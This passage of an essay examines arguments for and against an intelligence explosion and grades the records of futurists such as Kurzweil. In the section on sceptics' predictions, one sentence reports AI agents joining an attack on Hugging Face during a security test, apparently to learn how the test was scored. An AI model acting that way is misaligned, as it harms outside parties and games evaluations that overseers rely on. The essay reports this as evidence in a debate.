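The second premise depends on how people build the first human-level machine. Chalmers calls a method extendible if it is easy to improve in ways that yield more intelligent systems. Having children is the standard way to create human-level intelligence, but it isn't obviously extendible, because getting better at reproduction doesn't produce cleverer children. Simulating a brain has the same drawback, because a more accurate copy is only as clever as the original. Chalmers expected machine learning, in which a program improves through exposure to data, to be extendible. He thought that once it had produced a human-level system, people would soon improve the learning algorithm and get a more intelligent one.

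Walsh replied that progress in learning algorithms had been neither fast nor easy, and that these algorithms often reach a limit on a task that no amount of tuning can raise. He added that learning to recognize speech does not teach a program to learn better. Most people, too, find it easier to get better at chess than at learning in general.

The point about ceilings bears on the second premise, though that premise allows decades for somebody to find a way past them. The point about speech recognition counts against the third premise, which requires machines to take over the work of improvement, and not against the second, in which people do that work. Walsh's evidence for this point is also dated. In 2016 he could write that human researchers had made every improvement to deep learning, the branch of machine learning that uses large neural networks, but AI companies now use their own models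 in their research.

### Whether the gains shrink

The argument depends most on its third premise. Chalmers's case for a runaway increase in intelligence relies on what he calls the proportionality thesis, the claim that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If the thesis is right and people build a machine 10 per cent more intelligent than they are, that machine can build another that is 10 per cent more intelligent again, and 49 such steps are enough for a hundredfold increase.

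But the gains might halve each time, from 10 per cent to 5 per cent to 2.5 per cent and so on. The machines would then keep improving forever, but their total gain, even with compounding, would never exceed about 21 per cent.

A simple model makes the difference precise. Let the first improvement be worth 1 unit and let each later one be worth r times the one before. The total T is then

T = 1 + r + r² + r³ + …

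Everything after the first term is r times the whole series, so T = 1 + rT, which gives T = 1/(1 − r) if r is below 1. If r is 1 or more, the sum grows without limit.

| r | Total after 5 improvements | After 20 | After 100 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 4.1 | 8.8 | 10.0 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 4.9 | 18.2 | 63.4 | 100 |
| 1 | 5 | 20 | 100 | none |
| 1.1 | 6.1 | 57.3 | about 138,000 | none |

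Walsh uses the top row. If the first improvement adds half the machine's original intelligence, and each later improvement adds half as much as the one before, the machine never more than doubles its intelligence.

The table also shows why early results are weak evidence about whether the total has a limit. After five improvements, an observer could hardly tell r = 0.99, where the total has a limit, from r = 1, where it does not. The value of r could also change. If it were 1.1 for the first ten improvements and 0.8 from then on, the total would level off at about 25, even though the first ten showed clear acceleration.

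Growth without a limit can also be slow. At r = 1 each improvement adds the same amount, so if each takes ten years, a century adds ten units. A process with a limit could still change the world if the limit were high enough. Chalmers imagines a being that achieves in one second what the hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, achieved in five years. He thinks greater speed and numbers might make this possible even if machines could not become much cleverer than people in any other way. He is probably right about the thinking, but the Manhattan Project also had to build reactors and produce plutonium in them, and a designer who finished in a second would still have had to wait for the plutonium.

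Drew McDermott, one of the critics Chalmers answered in 2012, objected that the argument is unsound because intelligence will converge on a limit if each machine improves on the last by a shrinking amount. Chalmers replied that his definitions require each machine in the series to exceed its maker by at least a fixed amount. This answers the logical objection but leaves open whether such a series will ever exist. Chalmers agreed that this was the key issue and was mildly disappointed that none of the commentators had focused on it.

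### Thorstad's objections to sustained growth

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad grants for the sake of argument that general intelligence exists and that machines may approach the human level. He then gives five reasons to doubt that their intelligence would keep growing fast enough for long enough to produce a singularity.

Thorstad begins with the burden of proof. An economy growing at 2 per cent a year takes almost 350 years to grow a thousandfold, and a quantity that doubles every two years takes 20 years. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) includes a model in which machine intelligence grows a thousandfold in under 18 months. Thorstad thinks a claim that far outside ordinary experience should start with a low probability and needs excellent evidence to raise it.

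Chalmers supported proportionality with one comparison. Alan Turing's design abilities, he suggested, were only a little greater than an average person's, yet Turing could design a computer and the average person could design nothing of importance. Thorstad objects that this is a single observation from the earliest days of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, and that critics can grant proportionality in that case. He also points out that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was without being able to design a computer, so greater intelligence need not bring greater design ability. Both objections succeed and leave the third premise with very little direct support, though they don't show it to be false.

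Thorstad's positive evidence comes largely from the history of research, which he compares to fishing in a pond where the gullible fish are caught first. American regulators approved over forty new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research in the 1950s, and fewer than one in the 2000s. Moore's law (the doubling of hardware capacity every two years) continued from 1971 to 2014 only because the semiconductor industry increased its research effort eighteen-fold.

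The semiconductor figure weakens the case for an intelligence explosion less than it seems to. There were about 21 doublings in those 43 years, so each required roughly 14 per cent more effort than the last. Good's argument depends on whether each doubling of hardware also raised the machines' ability to do research by more than 14 per cent. People did the research in those years, so the record doesn't show whether it did.

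Suppose AI systems took over all chip research, starting with the same combined ability as the human researchers. Suppose also that their ability doubled whenever hardware did, perhaps because twice as many could run at once. The first doubling takes 24 months. The next requires 1.14 times as much research, but the systems have twice the ability, so it takes 1.14/2 as long, or about 14 months. The one after that takes about 8. Infinitely many doublings would fit into less than five years, and the twenty-fifth would take a minute and a half. No factory could build chips that fast, so the calculation must fail well before then, but it shows that progress can accelerate even as ideas get steadily harder to find.

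Suppose instead that each doubling of hardware adds only a fixed amount of research ability, equal to what the machines had at the start. The first doubling still doubles their ability, but the second raises it by only a half and the third by a third. People would see a burst of rapid progress that faded. The time per doubling would shrink to about eight months by the seventh, then lengthen until the twenty-fifth took two years, as the first did.

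Bostrom's argument is closer to the first supposition and Thorstad's to the second. Thorstad says that exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear gains in chess, Go and weather prediction. He adds that the number of transistors in the best chips grew 33-millionfold in fifty years, but that few people would call computers 33 million times more intelligent.

But the chess result depends on the scale. Players' strength is usually measured by Elo rating, where a 400-point lead means odds of about ten to one and an 800-point lead about a hundred to one. A program that gains 400 points every decade improves linearly in rating but exponentially in its odds against a fixed opponent. Chalmers and Walsh both concede that choosing a logarithmic scale can turn exponential growth in intelligence into linear growth. A better question is how much a given improvement speeds up the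 next one, which chess ratings don't measure.

Thorstad's argument about bottlenecks does not depend on the choice of scale. If one-tenth of a process cannot be made faster, the whole process can never run more than ten times as fast. Chip-making requires mines, power stations and factories, and even pure software research has to wait for experiments to finish. A tenfold acceleration would still be momentous, so the argument is stronger against the most extreme versions of the explosion than against a fast one.

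Walsh also expects physical limits to slow growth, as they have with transistors, which are now only about ten times as wide as an atom. Chalmers agrees that limits exist but would be surprised if evolution had stopped close to them. Walsh answers that there is little reason to think they lie far above human intelligence either, and on present knowledge both men can only guess.

### What AI companies have measured

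Since Chalmers and Walsh wrote, AI companies have begun to use AI systems to build their successors, so researchers can now look for the loop directly. Anthropic has published figures for the share of its AI research done by its Claude models. It made the measurements itself and has a commercial interest in how capable its models appear. But in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the technical and safety report released with the model in September 2026, the company said it had found no sustained twofold speed-up.

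Because of Thorstad's bottleneck, a model can do much of the work without doubling the pace of research. If machines instantly completed a quarter of a laboratory's research, the whole would go only a third faster. If half of a project's time is spent waiting for experiments, even perfect automation of the other half can at most double its speed.

A share of the work is therefore a poor substitute for r. To estimate r, a company would have to compare successive models and check whether each contributed more to its successor than it received from its predecessor. Even a large one-time jump in speed is compatible with an r well below 1. The absence of a twofold speed-up is real evidence against an explosion already in progress, but weak evidence about later decades, because the premise is about machines more intelligent than any person.

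### Nielsen's three steps

Nielsen gets from doubts like these to a number by dividing the claim into steps. Let A be the arrival of human-level machines within 100 years, B their rapid and repeated improvement of their own intelligence, and C a transformation that leaves the world unrecognizable. C requires B and B requires A, so

p(C) = p(A) × p(B given A) × p(C given B).

If all three factors are 0.1, their product is 0.001. If all three are 0.9, it is 0.729. Two people can therefore differ in confidence by a factor of more than seven hundred while disagreeing only moderately at each step.

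Nielsen does not allow quite so low a figure, because he thinks a reasonable person would give the last step at least 0.2.

| Step | Firm sceptic | Moderate range | Firm enthusiast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-level AI within 100 years | 0.1 | 0.2 to 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Rapid self-improvement, given that | 0.1 | 0.2 to 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Unrecognizable world, given both | 0.2 | 0.3 to 0.8 | 0.9 |
| All three | 0.002 | 0.012 to 0.512 | 0.729 |

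He avoids extreme values because people are overconfident. In a 1960 experiment he cites, people who said they were completely certain they could spell a word spelled it correctly only 80 per cent of the time.

A commenter on Nielsen's essay spotted a flaw in the procedure. Almost any step can be split into smaller ones, such as whether the new machines will take any interest in the physical world. If each smaller step also gets a probability between 0.2 and 0.9, splitting one step into two changes the range to between 0.04 and 0.81, although nothing about the world has changed. With six steps at 0.1 each, the sceptic's answer would be one in a million. Nielsen replied that his equation is true however many steps it contains. That is correct, but the commenter was objecting to the ranges, which have to get narrower and higher as the steps get smaller.

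A futurist can still use the method if she checks its answer against her direct judgment of the whole claim. It is most useful for showing where she disagrees with someone. Walsh and Chalmers, for example, would both give the first step a high probability but disagree about the second. A client who learns this knows which evidence to watch for.

### High stakes and ridiculous ideas

Chalmers also thinks that even a small chance of an intelligence explosion makes it worth working out what forms it might take and whether we can influence them, because it could end disease and poverty or end the human race. In his 2012 reply he argued that if there is a 1 per cent chance of a singularity in the next century, at least a hundred people should be thinking hard about it now.

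That modest demand is reasonable at 1 per cent. It would be less reasonable at one in a billion, because anyone can invent a catastrophe so large that multiplying it by a tiny probability still gives an enormous number. The argument from stakes therefore works only if we already have good reason to think the claim is probable enough to act on. It also depends on whether thinking would help. Chalmers concedes that it might not, but says we can't judge that without doing a good deal of thinking first. This justifies an initial look at the singularity, and whether to look further depends on what we find.

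Jim Dator, a futurist who taught for many years at the University of Hawaii, has a rule that any useful idea about the future should appear ridiculous. The rule is sound because the future will differ from the present in ways that people now find implausible, so an idea that strikes everyone as sensible probably just extends what they already believe. Professionals whose clients snigger at the singularity can take encouragement from this, since ridicule doesn't show that an idea is wrong.

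But sounding ridiculous is a poor test of which ideas deserve attention, because far too many useless ideas pass it. Suppose that 5 of every 1,000 ideas about the future turn out to be useful, that all 5 sound ridiculous, and that so do 495 of the others. Even on these generous assumptions, an idea that sounds ridiculous has only a 1 per cent chance of being useful, compared with 0.5 per cent for ideas in general.

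A teacher at one of Chalmers's talks gave a good example, which defines a superteacher as someone whom we teach to surpass every existing teacher. Teaching teachers is a kind of teaching, so a superteacher could train even better ones, and there would unquestionably be a "teaching explosion". This is Good's argument with one word changed, and it sounds at least as ridiculous. Explaining why it fails requires facts about teaching. A teacher who is 10 per cent better may not produce pupils who are 10 per cent better at teaching, and the pupils' brains have limited capacity. A defender of Good then has to show that machines differ in those respects, and they may, because engineers can add capacity to a computer but not to a pupil's brain.

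Nielsen gave a similar answer to a commenter who feared that his method would make any "tea-cups in the sky" respectable. A teapot in orbit around Saturn could have got there only on one of a few spacecraft, and engineers would have noticed the extra weight, so we have a definite reason to give it a tiny probability. Nobody has an equally definite reason to dismiss an intelligence explosion, so it deserves more of a futurist's time than the teapot does.

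### What credences the evidence permits

Chalmers's premises suggest a way to structure an estimate for this century. The ranges below are judgments, and readers who weigh the arguments differently can substitute their own.

| Step | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Human-level AI by 2100 | 0.6 | 0.95 |
| Machines cleverer than any person soon after | 0.7 | 0.95 |
| Gains that hold up long enough to go far beyond that | 0.05 | 0.5 |
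| No ban, disaster or loss of interest | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| All four | 0.01 | 0.36 |

The first two rows are high because critics such as Walsh accept them. The third is much lower because Thorstad showed that proportionality rests on almost no evidence, and the doubling times above show how easily a burst of progress can fade. It is still well above zero because his semiconductor figures are compatible with an explosion if machines' research ability keeps up with their hardware. Chalmers thought the most likely defeater was a lack of motivation, which includes deliberate prevention. When he asked cadets and staff at West Point whether the American government might try to stop such research, the consensus was that it would not, for fear that a foreign power would get there first.

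These figures are for an explosion at some point before 2100. The probability of one by 2030 must be lower, since the same steps would have to fit into a few years. A futurist who thinks of further steps should check the total by asking whether she would really bet at those odds, as Nielsen's commenter would recommend.

Of the three futurists who might have advised the regional government, the two with credences of 0.02 and 0.3 could defend their figures on this evidence. They would recommend different budgets, and neither would be unreasonable. The futurist at 0.9 could not defend that figure, because the probabilities of the four steps would have to average about 0.97. Chalmers's best evidence for the third step was the difference between Turing and an average person, which is too weak to support a probability that high.

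## How earlier forecasts by futurists, writers and sceptics turned out

A client who hears that an intelligence explosion has a probability of 0.3 may ask whether the forecaster has been right before instead of following the argument behind the number. Kurzweil's admirers like to answer that 86 per cent of his predictions came true, and sceptics can answer that the singularity has not arrived, but both records are weaker than they sound.

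### Calibration and the Brier score

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the predicted things happen. If a weather forecaster is well calibrated, it rains on about 70 per cent of the days to which she gave a 70 per cent chance of rain. A common measure of overall accuracy is the Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier. For each forecast, take the stated probability p and the outcome o, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The score for n forecasts is the average squared difference:

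B = [(p₁ − o₁)² + (p₂ − o₂)² + … + (pₙ − oₙ)²]/n

A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who is always certain and always wrong scores 1. Suppose three people forecast the same ten events, five of which happen.

| Forecaster | Probabilities given | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | 0.9 for all ten | (5 × 0.01 + 5 × 0.81)/10 | 0.41 |
| Cautious | 0.5 for all ten | (10 × 0.25)/10 | 0.25 |
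| Discerning | 0.8 for five, of which four happen; 0.2 for five, of which one happens | (8 × 0.04 + 2 × 0.64)/10 | 0.16 |

The cautious forecaster is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts don't tell her client which events to expect. The discerning forecaster is just as well calibrated and much more useful, while the bold one would have scored better by admitting ignorance.

Most futurists don't give probabilities for their forecasts. Kurzweil, for example, writes that things will happen, so a grader can count how many of his predictions came true but has to guess how sure he was of them.

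### Kurzweil's marks

Kurzweil's 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* described life in 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099. In January 2010 the blogger Michael Anissimov suggested that seven of the predictions for 2009 looked wrong. Kurzweil replied that he had made 108 predictions for that year, and that 89 were entirely correct and another 13 were "essentially correct", meaning they would come true within a few years. In *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism*, published in IEEE Spectrum, the journalist John Rennie calculated that Kurzweil was claiming to be at least 94.4 per cent accurate.

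By October, Kurzweil (2010) had raised his count to 147 predictions for 2009 from the same book. In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, he rated 115 entirely correct, 12 essentially correct, 17 partially correct and 3 wrong. His well-known success rate of 86 per cent combines the first two groups. If he kept his earlier ratings, only 25 of the 39 added predictions were entirely or essentially correct.

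Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford, divided Kurzweil's forecast for 2009 into 172 predictions and had nine volunteers rate them on a five-point scale from true to false, with "cannot decide" in the middle (*Assessing Kurzweil*, 2013). They rated 42 per cent true or weakly true and 46 per cent false or weakly false. A separate group, recruited through the website Youtopia, was harsher, at 30 and 57 per cent respectively.

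Armstrong repeated the exercise in 2020 with 105 predictions for 2019 and 34 assessors. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* reported the results as 12 per cent true, 12 per cent weakly true, 10 per cent undecided, 15 per cent weakly false and 52 per cent false. Five predictions were plainly false according to every assessor who rated them, and most of these concerned virtual reality that people could touch or mistake for the physical world.

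The programmer Dan Luu gave Kurzweil the lowest mark, 7 per cent. He graded a Wikipedia list of predictions that Peter Diamandis, who founded Singularity University with Kurzweil, had cited when praising Kurzweil's 86 per cent.

The last column of the table shows the Brier score Kurzweil would have earned if he had been 90 per cent sure of every prediction. The score excludes undecided cases and counts his "partially correct" ones as wrong.

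| Grader and predictions | Right or nearly right (%) | Wrong or nearly wrong (%) | Brier score at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, for 2009 | 86 | 14 | 0.12 |
| Nine volunteers, for 2009 | 42 | 46 | 0.43 |
| Youtopia volunteers, for 2009 | 30 | 57 | 0.53 |
| 34 volunteers, for 2019 | 24 | 67 | 0.60 |
| Luu, Wikipedia's list | 7 | 93 | 0.75 |

Kurzweil was almost perfectly calibrated by his own grading, but by anyone else's he would have scored better by giving every prediction a probability of 0.5. The last two rows cover different predictions from the first three, but the first three alone differ by more than fifty percentage points on his predictions for a single year.

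### Why the graders disagree

Many of the disputes are about the meaning of ordinary words such as "common" and "computer". Kurzweil predicted that three-dimensional chips would be "commonly used" by 2009. He marked this correct because makers of image sensors and some other devices stacked their circuits vertically, yet his essay also cites a forecast that one important type of 3D chip would have 6 per cent of the semiconductor market by 2015. He also predicted that most portable computers would have no keyboard, and defended this by counting music players as computers. When a critic objected that few people wore displays that project images onto the eye, he answered that he had never said they would be common, but a military prototype is enough to fulfil a prediction that requires only that a thing exist somewhere.

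Dates cause similar trouble. In 2010 Kurzweil excused some predictions that came true late by saying that the book had named decades, not years. He later told Fortune (2017) that 78 per cent of the predictions had been right "exactly to the year", and an article from AI for Good, a United Nations programme, quotes him as saying that 86 per cent were. The 86 per cent figure contradicts his own count, because it includes the 12 predictions he had classed as only essentially correct on account of their lateness.

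Graders must also decide what counts as one prediction. Kurzweil predicted that intelligent roads would be used for long-distance travel and that local roads would still be mostly conventional. One of Armstrong's volunteers marked the first part false and the second true. That gives Kurzweil one success out of two, though all he got right was that local roads would stay as they were. Another reader pointed out that separate predictions about chips in laptops and chips in supercomputers are right or wrong together, so a forecaster who is right about one trend can be credited with several successes.

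The graders' interests and knowledge also matter. Kurzweil sold books and lectures on the strength of his record. The volunteers had less at stake, but they knew whose predictions they were rating, and some may not have known about the newest devices. Before recruiting anyone, Armstrong rated ten randomly chosen predictions himself and found five true to some extent, four false and one impossible to classify. His nine volunteers got similar results, which is by far the best reason to prefer their marks to either extreme.

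None of these gradings measures how hard the predictions were. Armstrong thought that even 30 per cent was well above chance, because many of the claims were specific, but nobody has calculated what score chance would produce. Some of the successful predictions were easy. Rennie notes that Kurzweil won praise for predicting in 1990 that people would use networked computers for everyday tasks, although the French were already using almost three million terminals in 1987 to look up telephone numbers and chat with strangers. One of Armstrong's readers proposed a better test, which would ask non-experts which of a futurist's new predictions they agree with and check ten years later whether the futurist had been more accurate than they were.

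### Other futurists and three novelists

Luu scored Kurzweil along with everyone else on Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists whose predictions were old and clear enough to judge. The physicist Michio Kaku got 3 per cent and the business futurist Patrick Dixon 10 per cent. Alvin Toffler and John Naisbitt, who wrote two of the best-selling books about the future, were mostly too vague to score.

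For comparison, Luu looked at people he remembered as having been right. He gave the programmer Steve Yegge 4.5 out of 9 for predictions about the software industry, and he cites the economist Bryan Caplan's report of winning 23 out of 23 public bets. Luu admits that choosing successes from memory may bias the comparison. A high percentage can also mean little. Caplan waits for someone to say something rash and bets against it, which is a good way to win bets but reveals little about what the world will look like in twenty years.

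Luu blames the futurists' failures on a habit of applying one big idea to subjects they understood only superficially. Dixon, for example, correctly predicted that telephone lines would get cheaper, and concluded that households would have many of them. He didn't foresee that mobile phones and digital connections would make the extra lines unnecessary. Anyone who draws conclusions about society from a trend in computing power can make the same mistake.

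Holden Karnofsky, who worked at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, judged past futurists more kindly in his 2022 essay *The Track Record of Futurists Seems … Fine*. He drew on work by the consultancy Arb Research, which had collected and scored predictions by Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, and thought Asimov had done best and Heinlein worst. Heinlein's predictions from 1950 were mixed. He expected a personal telephone small enough to carry in a handbag, but also that people would have explored the solar system by 2000.

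Karnofsky rated Kurzweil somewhere between "mediocre" and "fine", relying on Armstrong's two exercises. Luu objected that Karnofsky had counted "weakly true" predictions as true, which raises the success rate for the 2019 predictions from 12 to 24 per cent. The strict figure would suit someone planning to build a product around the details of a prediction, and the lenient one someone who wanted a general sense of direction. Linch (2022), in *[Linkpost] Dan Luu* notes that Luu also took the futurists' failures as evidence against present-day attempts to forecast the long-term future. That argument is stronger if the record is worse, so the disagreement over scoring also affects how much to trust those attempts.

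These results suggest that someone who knows only that Kurzweil expects something could start with a probability of 0.4 if he expects it within ten years, and about 0.25 if he expects it within twenty. Those figures are decent for bold claims, but far below the certainty that "will" implies. She should start lower still for the singularity, which he dates to 2045, because it was forty years away when he published that date and it depends on many other things happening first.

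She might make an exception for software. One of Armstrong's readers observed in 2020 that Kurzweil had overestimated changes in hardware and biology but had done much better on things like speech recognition and machine translation. His best-known prediction about AI, that a machine would pass for human in conversation by 2029, seemed preposterous to many in 1999. The New Republic's *The Machines Are Proving Ray Kurzweil Right—Sort Of* reports his reply that by 2024 an AI had to play dumb to seem human. He did worse on medicine, writing in 2001 that within ten years it would be adding more than a year to life expectancy every year. Luu found that the worldwide gain was then about 0.3 years per year, and that by 2016 Kurzweil had moved the date to 2029.

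Novelists can fairly be judged as forecasters only on what they assert in their own voices, because putting something in a story is not the same as predicting it. William Gibson, for example, has said that he knew nothing about computers when he wrote *Neuromancer*, the 1984 novel that made the word "cyberspace" popular.

### Whether people put the great event in their own lifetimes

The technology writer Kevin Kelly proposed what he called the Maes-Garreau law, after the computer scientist Pattie Maes and the journalist Joel Garreau. It holds that people who look forward to a great technological change tend to predict it for the latest date they could still be alive to enjoy it. If that were true, the date someone predicted for the singularity would reflect their age more than the likely progress of machines.

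Kurzweil seems to fit the law, at least if he lives to 97. But a few famous cases can't establish it, because anyone can pick the ones that fit. In 2012, Armstrong and Sotala tested the law on 95 dated predictions of human-level AI, comparing each date with the forecaster's life expectancy. They found no sign that the dates clustered near the end of the forecasters' lives.

They did find that more than a third of the forecasters put human-level AI between 16 and 25 years ahead. This differs from the Maes-Garreau law, under which a forecaster of 30 would choose a date about fifty years away and one of 70 a date about ten years away. If both say twenty years, the younger would be 50 when AI arrives and the older would be 90. Most forecasters under 60 will still have placed AI within their own lifetimes, so the suspicion behind the law looks right even though its explanation is wrong.

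A predicted date twenty years away is soon enough to interest an audience and far enough off that few people will check it. This is a better reason to distrust such forecasts than the forecasters' fear of death, and it applies equally to forecasters who dread the machines. The experts' dates were also hard to distinguish from those of non-experts and from earlier predictions that had already failed.

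### The sceptics' own predictions

Sceptics make predictions too. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) examines five forecasts, including the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus's attack on AI. Three novelists who argued about the singularity between 2011 and 2014 made claims specific enough to check in late 2026.

The clearest disagreement was over whether anyone would pay for strong AI. In 2014 Naam wrote that very little work on it was happening because nobody had a reason to fund it. He doubted that anyone would want a self-driving car that had its own opinions and might ask for a raise. The science fiction writer Bruce Sterling, whom Edge quotes, had likewise written that a singularity "has no business model". The novelist William Hertling replied to Naam in February 2014 that billions of dollars were already going into general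 AI, and that customers would want machines with initiative.

Hertling was right. By 2026 the largest technology companies were spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on data centres, much of it for AI, and several said openly that they were trying to build general intelligence. He was less accurate about the details. He named the American and European brain research programmes as the big projects, but the money went to companies training models on text. Naam can fairly say that by strong AI he meant a sentient machine, and that he expected strong demand for an AI secretary that was "all artifice". That forecast of demand has held up very well. But a machine could speed up AI research without being sentient, so the lack of a market for sentience didn't support his conclusion that the singularity was far away.

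All three writers rejected the sort of hard take-off that Vinge had found imaginable. None has happened, so they have been right so far. But a prediction that something won't happen can be proved wrong but never confirmed, and twelve years without a hard take-off are weak evidence about a machine that nobody had yet built.

Naam argued from the assumption that the difficulty of designing an intelligence grows with the square of its level. If a team builds an AI twice as capable as itself, that AI can build one about 41 per cent more capable than itself, the next gain is 19 per cent, and the levels approach twice that of the first AI. These figures hold if each AI gets the same amount of time and starts from scratch. Suppose the team has an ability of 1 and works for four years. It produces 4 units of effort, enough to build an AI of level √4 = 2. That AI produces 8 units in its four years,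 so its successor reaches √8 ≈ 2.8. Later AIs get closer and closer to level 4.

But engineers build on earlier work. If each machine adds its effort to everything done before, the second reaches level √(4 + 8) ≈ 3.5, the third 5.1 and the fourth 6.8. The gains settle at about 2 levels every four years and never stop. Naam's assumption therefore rules out an explosion but allows steady improvement far past the human level.

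Hertling also doubted a hard take-off, but for a more practical reason. An AI that needed 12 hours to train and test each idea for improving itself would take 1.4 years to get through a thousand ideas one at a time. He expected a soft take-off instead, with copies spreading as hardware got cheaper, until a system that had once needed 10,000 computers ran on one. Copies of AI models have since spread to millions of users. He expected such copies to form a civilization of machines running faster than human thought some twenty years after the first general AI, and it is too early to tell whether they will. He guessed that the singularity might be twenty or thirty years off, which would put it in 2034 at the earliest.

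Stross went further than the other two. In 2011 he wrote, in a passage quoted by Boing Boing, that there would be no hard take-off, no slow one, and no "AI-mediated exponential outburst" of any kind. His prediction that there would be no slow take-off is now in doubt, because AI models do a growing share of the research at the companies that make them. However, the evidence that this has greatly increased the pace of research is weak.

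Stross also predicted "increasingly solicitous machines" with the intelligence of a serving hand, which is a fair description of the assistants people use today. In *Three arguments against the singularity* he added that such a machine would have no sense of self to compete with its owner's needs, and would be no more likely to raise its own intelligence than your right hand is to "grow a motorcycle". This has held up badly, because a machine needs no wish to improve itself if its owners tell it to work on better machines, and they do. Machines built to serve don't always obey, either. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that hundreds of OpenAI's agents had joined an attack on the company Hugging Face during a security test, apparently to find out how the test's scoring worked. They could have done this without a sense of self, so Stross may have been right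 that such machines lack one but wrong to think this made them safe.

The predictions about uploading, or copying a human mind into a computer, are all unresolved. Stross expected a religious war before uploading became widespread. Naam expected a supercomputer to be able to simulate a human brain in real time by about 2035 to 2040. He also said there was no sign that anyone would scan a living brain down to individual synapses within the next century.

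Cautious professionals have not done much better than the novelists. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys AI experts and people with strong forecasting records, reported in 2026 that recent results on standard tests suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating AI progress. Machines can improve faster on tests than at ordinary work, so the experts may prove more accurate about the economy. But a futurist cannot correct for hype by halving every claim about AI, because cautious forecasters have recently underestimated progress.

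### Whether forecasting is a mistake in principle

In *Googling the Future*, David Sanford Horner argues that better methods and evidence cannot repair forecasting, because the enterprise is "conceptually and logically flawed". His main example is *The Singularity Is Near*, in which Kurzweil says what will happen rather than what may happen. Horner argues that Kurzweil, in his law of accelerating returns, ignores limiting factors and mistakes trends that may be temporary and local for a principle governing history. He also objects on moral grounds that people who believe in such laws stop thinking of technology as something they can choose and shape.

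The gradings support much of this. Life expectancy did not accelerate as Kurzweil said it would, and Dixon's telephone lines show that even a real trend can mislead. But these are reasons to think particular forecasts were bad, whereas Horner needs to show that good forecasts are impossible.

Karl Popper argued that nobody can predict what scientists will discover, because anyone who could would already have made the discovery. Since technology depends on discoveries, it would follow that nobody can predict the course of technology either. The first step is sound, but a person can predict that something will improve without knowing how. An engineer in 1970 could have expected computers to keep getting cheaper without being able to design a chip from 1990.

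The psychologist Philip Tetlock, whose work Luu summarizes, found that some people are better than others at forecasting questions with near dates, and that expert accuracy on political and economic questions falls towards chance about five years out. If forecasting were logically flawed, nobody would be consistently better at it except by luck, and short-range forecasts would fail too. The gradual decline suggests that small unforeseen events accumulate until they outweigh what the forecaster knew. That is a practical limit rather than a logical one, though a severe one for anyone discussing 2045.

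Horner also relies on a forecast himself when he cites the long history of failed technological foresight as a reason to distrust the next attempt, because he is predicting future failures from past ones. The inference is sound, but he says nobody is entitled to make inferences of that kind. His argument would be stronger if he objected only to the word "will". A futurist who gives an event a probability of 0.1 leaves room for human choice, and after enough such forecasts her clients can check whether her probabilities match how often the events happen.

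## When advocacy of the singularity resembles religious faith

Many critics of the singularity call it a religion instead of arguing about its probability or its advocates' record. If they are right, a futurist who works with the idea may be helping to spread a creed, even if she thinks the singularity is very unlikely. But critics mean at least three things by the comparison, and each needs its own evidence.

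Some critics who compare advocacy of the singularity to religion mean that the idea has religious content, because it promises an escape from the body, eternal life and a last day. To show this, a critic has to compare texts and find shared features more specific than the hope of a better world. Others mean that believers hold the idea as a faith, so that evidence did not produce their confidence and could not reduce it. Comparing texts can't settle that, because two people may make the same prediction, one from a graph and the other out of longing. The critic has to watch how believers respond when the facts go against them. Still others mean that the idea organizes a movement, with groups, leaders and duties. The evidence for that would be memberships, money and how the movement treats people who express doubts.

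A person can be guilty of one of these without the others. Someone might expect to live forever as software because she thinks the evidence supports it, and drop the idea if the evidence changes. Someone else might have blind faith in a mundane claim, such as that computer chips will always get cheaper.

### "The rapture of the nerds"

The best-known comparison of singularity advocacy to religious faith is a joke, "the Rapture for nerds", which the Scottish novelist Ken MacLeod used in *The Cassini Division* (1998). Other writers soon repeated it as "the rapture of the nerds". In some Protestant traditions, the Rapture is the moment when Christ takes believers up to heaven and leaves everyone else behind. The joke is about what singularity advocates predict, and the comparison can be fair whether or not the prediction is true.

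Bruce Sterling described five reactions to the singularity in *The Singularity*, his 2004 talk to the Long Now Foundation, which promotes long-term thinking. Most people neither know nor care about it. Transhumanists, who want technology to free people from their present limits, look forward to becoming superhuman. Passive believers, whom he called the Rapture of the Nerds, wait for it to happen. A shrinking group is terrified. A resistance, which he associated with the computer scientist Bill Joy, wants society to give up some dangerous research. Sterling sympathized with the resistance.

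He accused the believers of complacency. In a speech he made up for them, they ask why anyone should bother to motivate voters or raise funds when a smooth line on a graph guarantees that they will soon be superhuman. The charge is about how people hold the belief, and it would be serious if he had quoted a real person.

Sterling himself engaged with the singularity that evening without believing in it, an approach that fits none of his five categories. He thought it was an end-of-history idea that already looked dated, since computer networks had sped up wildly but water networks had not. Yet he also imagined life after a singularity. He said that people would not feel they were living after anything, that most of their lives would seem banal to them, and that there would be several singularities on different schedules. He praised Vinge's idea too, because in science fiction it is better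 to be "fruitfully mistaken than dully accurate".

Cory Doctorow, interviewing Kurzweil in *When the Singularity is More Than a Literary Device*, admitted that he couldn't tell whether the singularity was a technical or a spiritual belief system. In *The Progressive Apocalypse and Other Futurismic Delights*, Doctorow (2007) suggested a reason for the resemblance. Many religious people believe the world has been declining since a lost paradise, and a continuing decline must end in an apocalypse. Believers in progress think each generation improves on the last, but he argued that progress must also end, if only because we run out of improvements to imagine, and that science fiction writers call this end the singularity.

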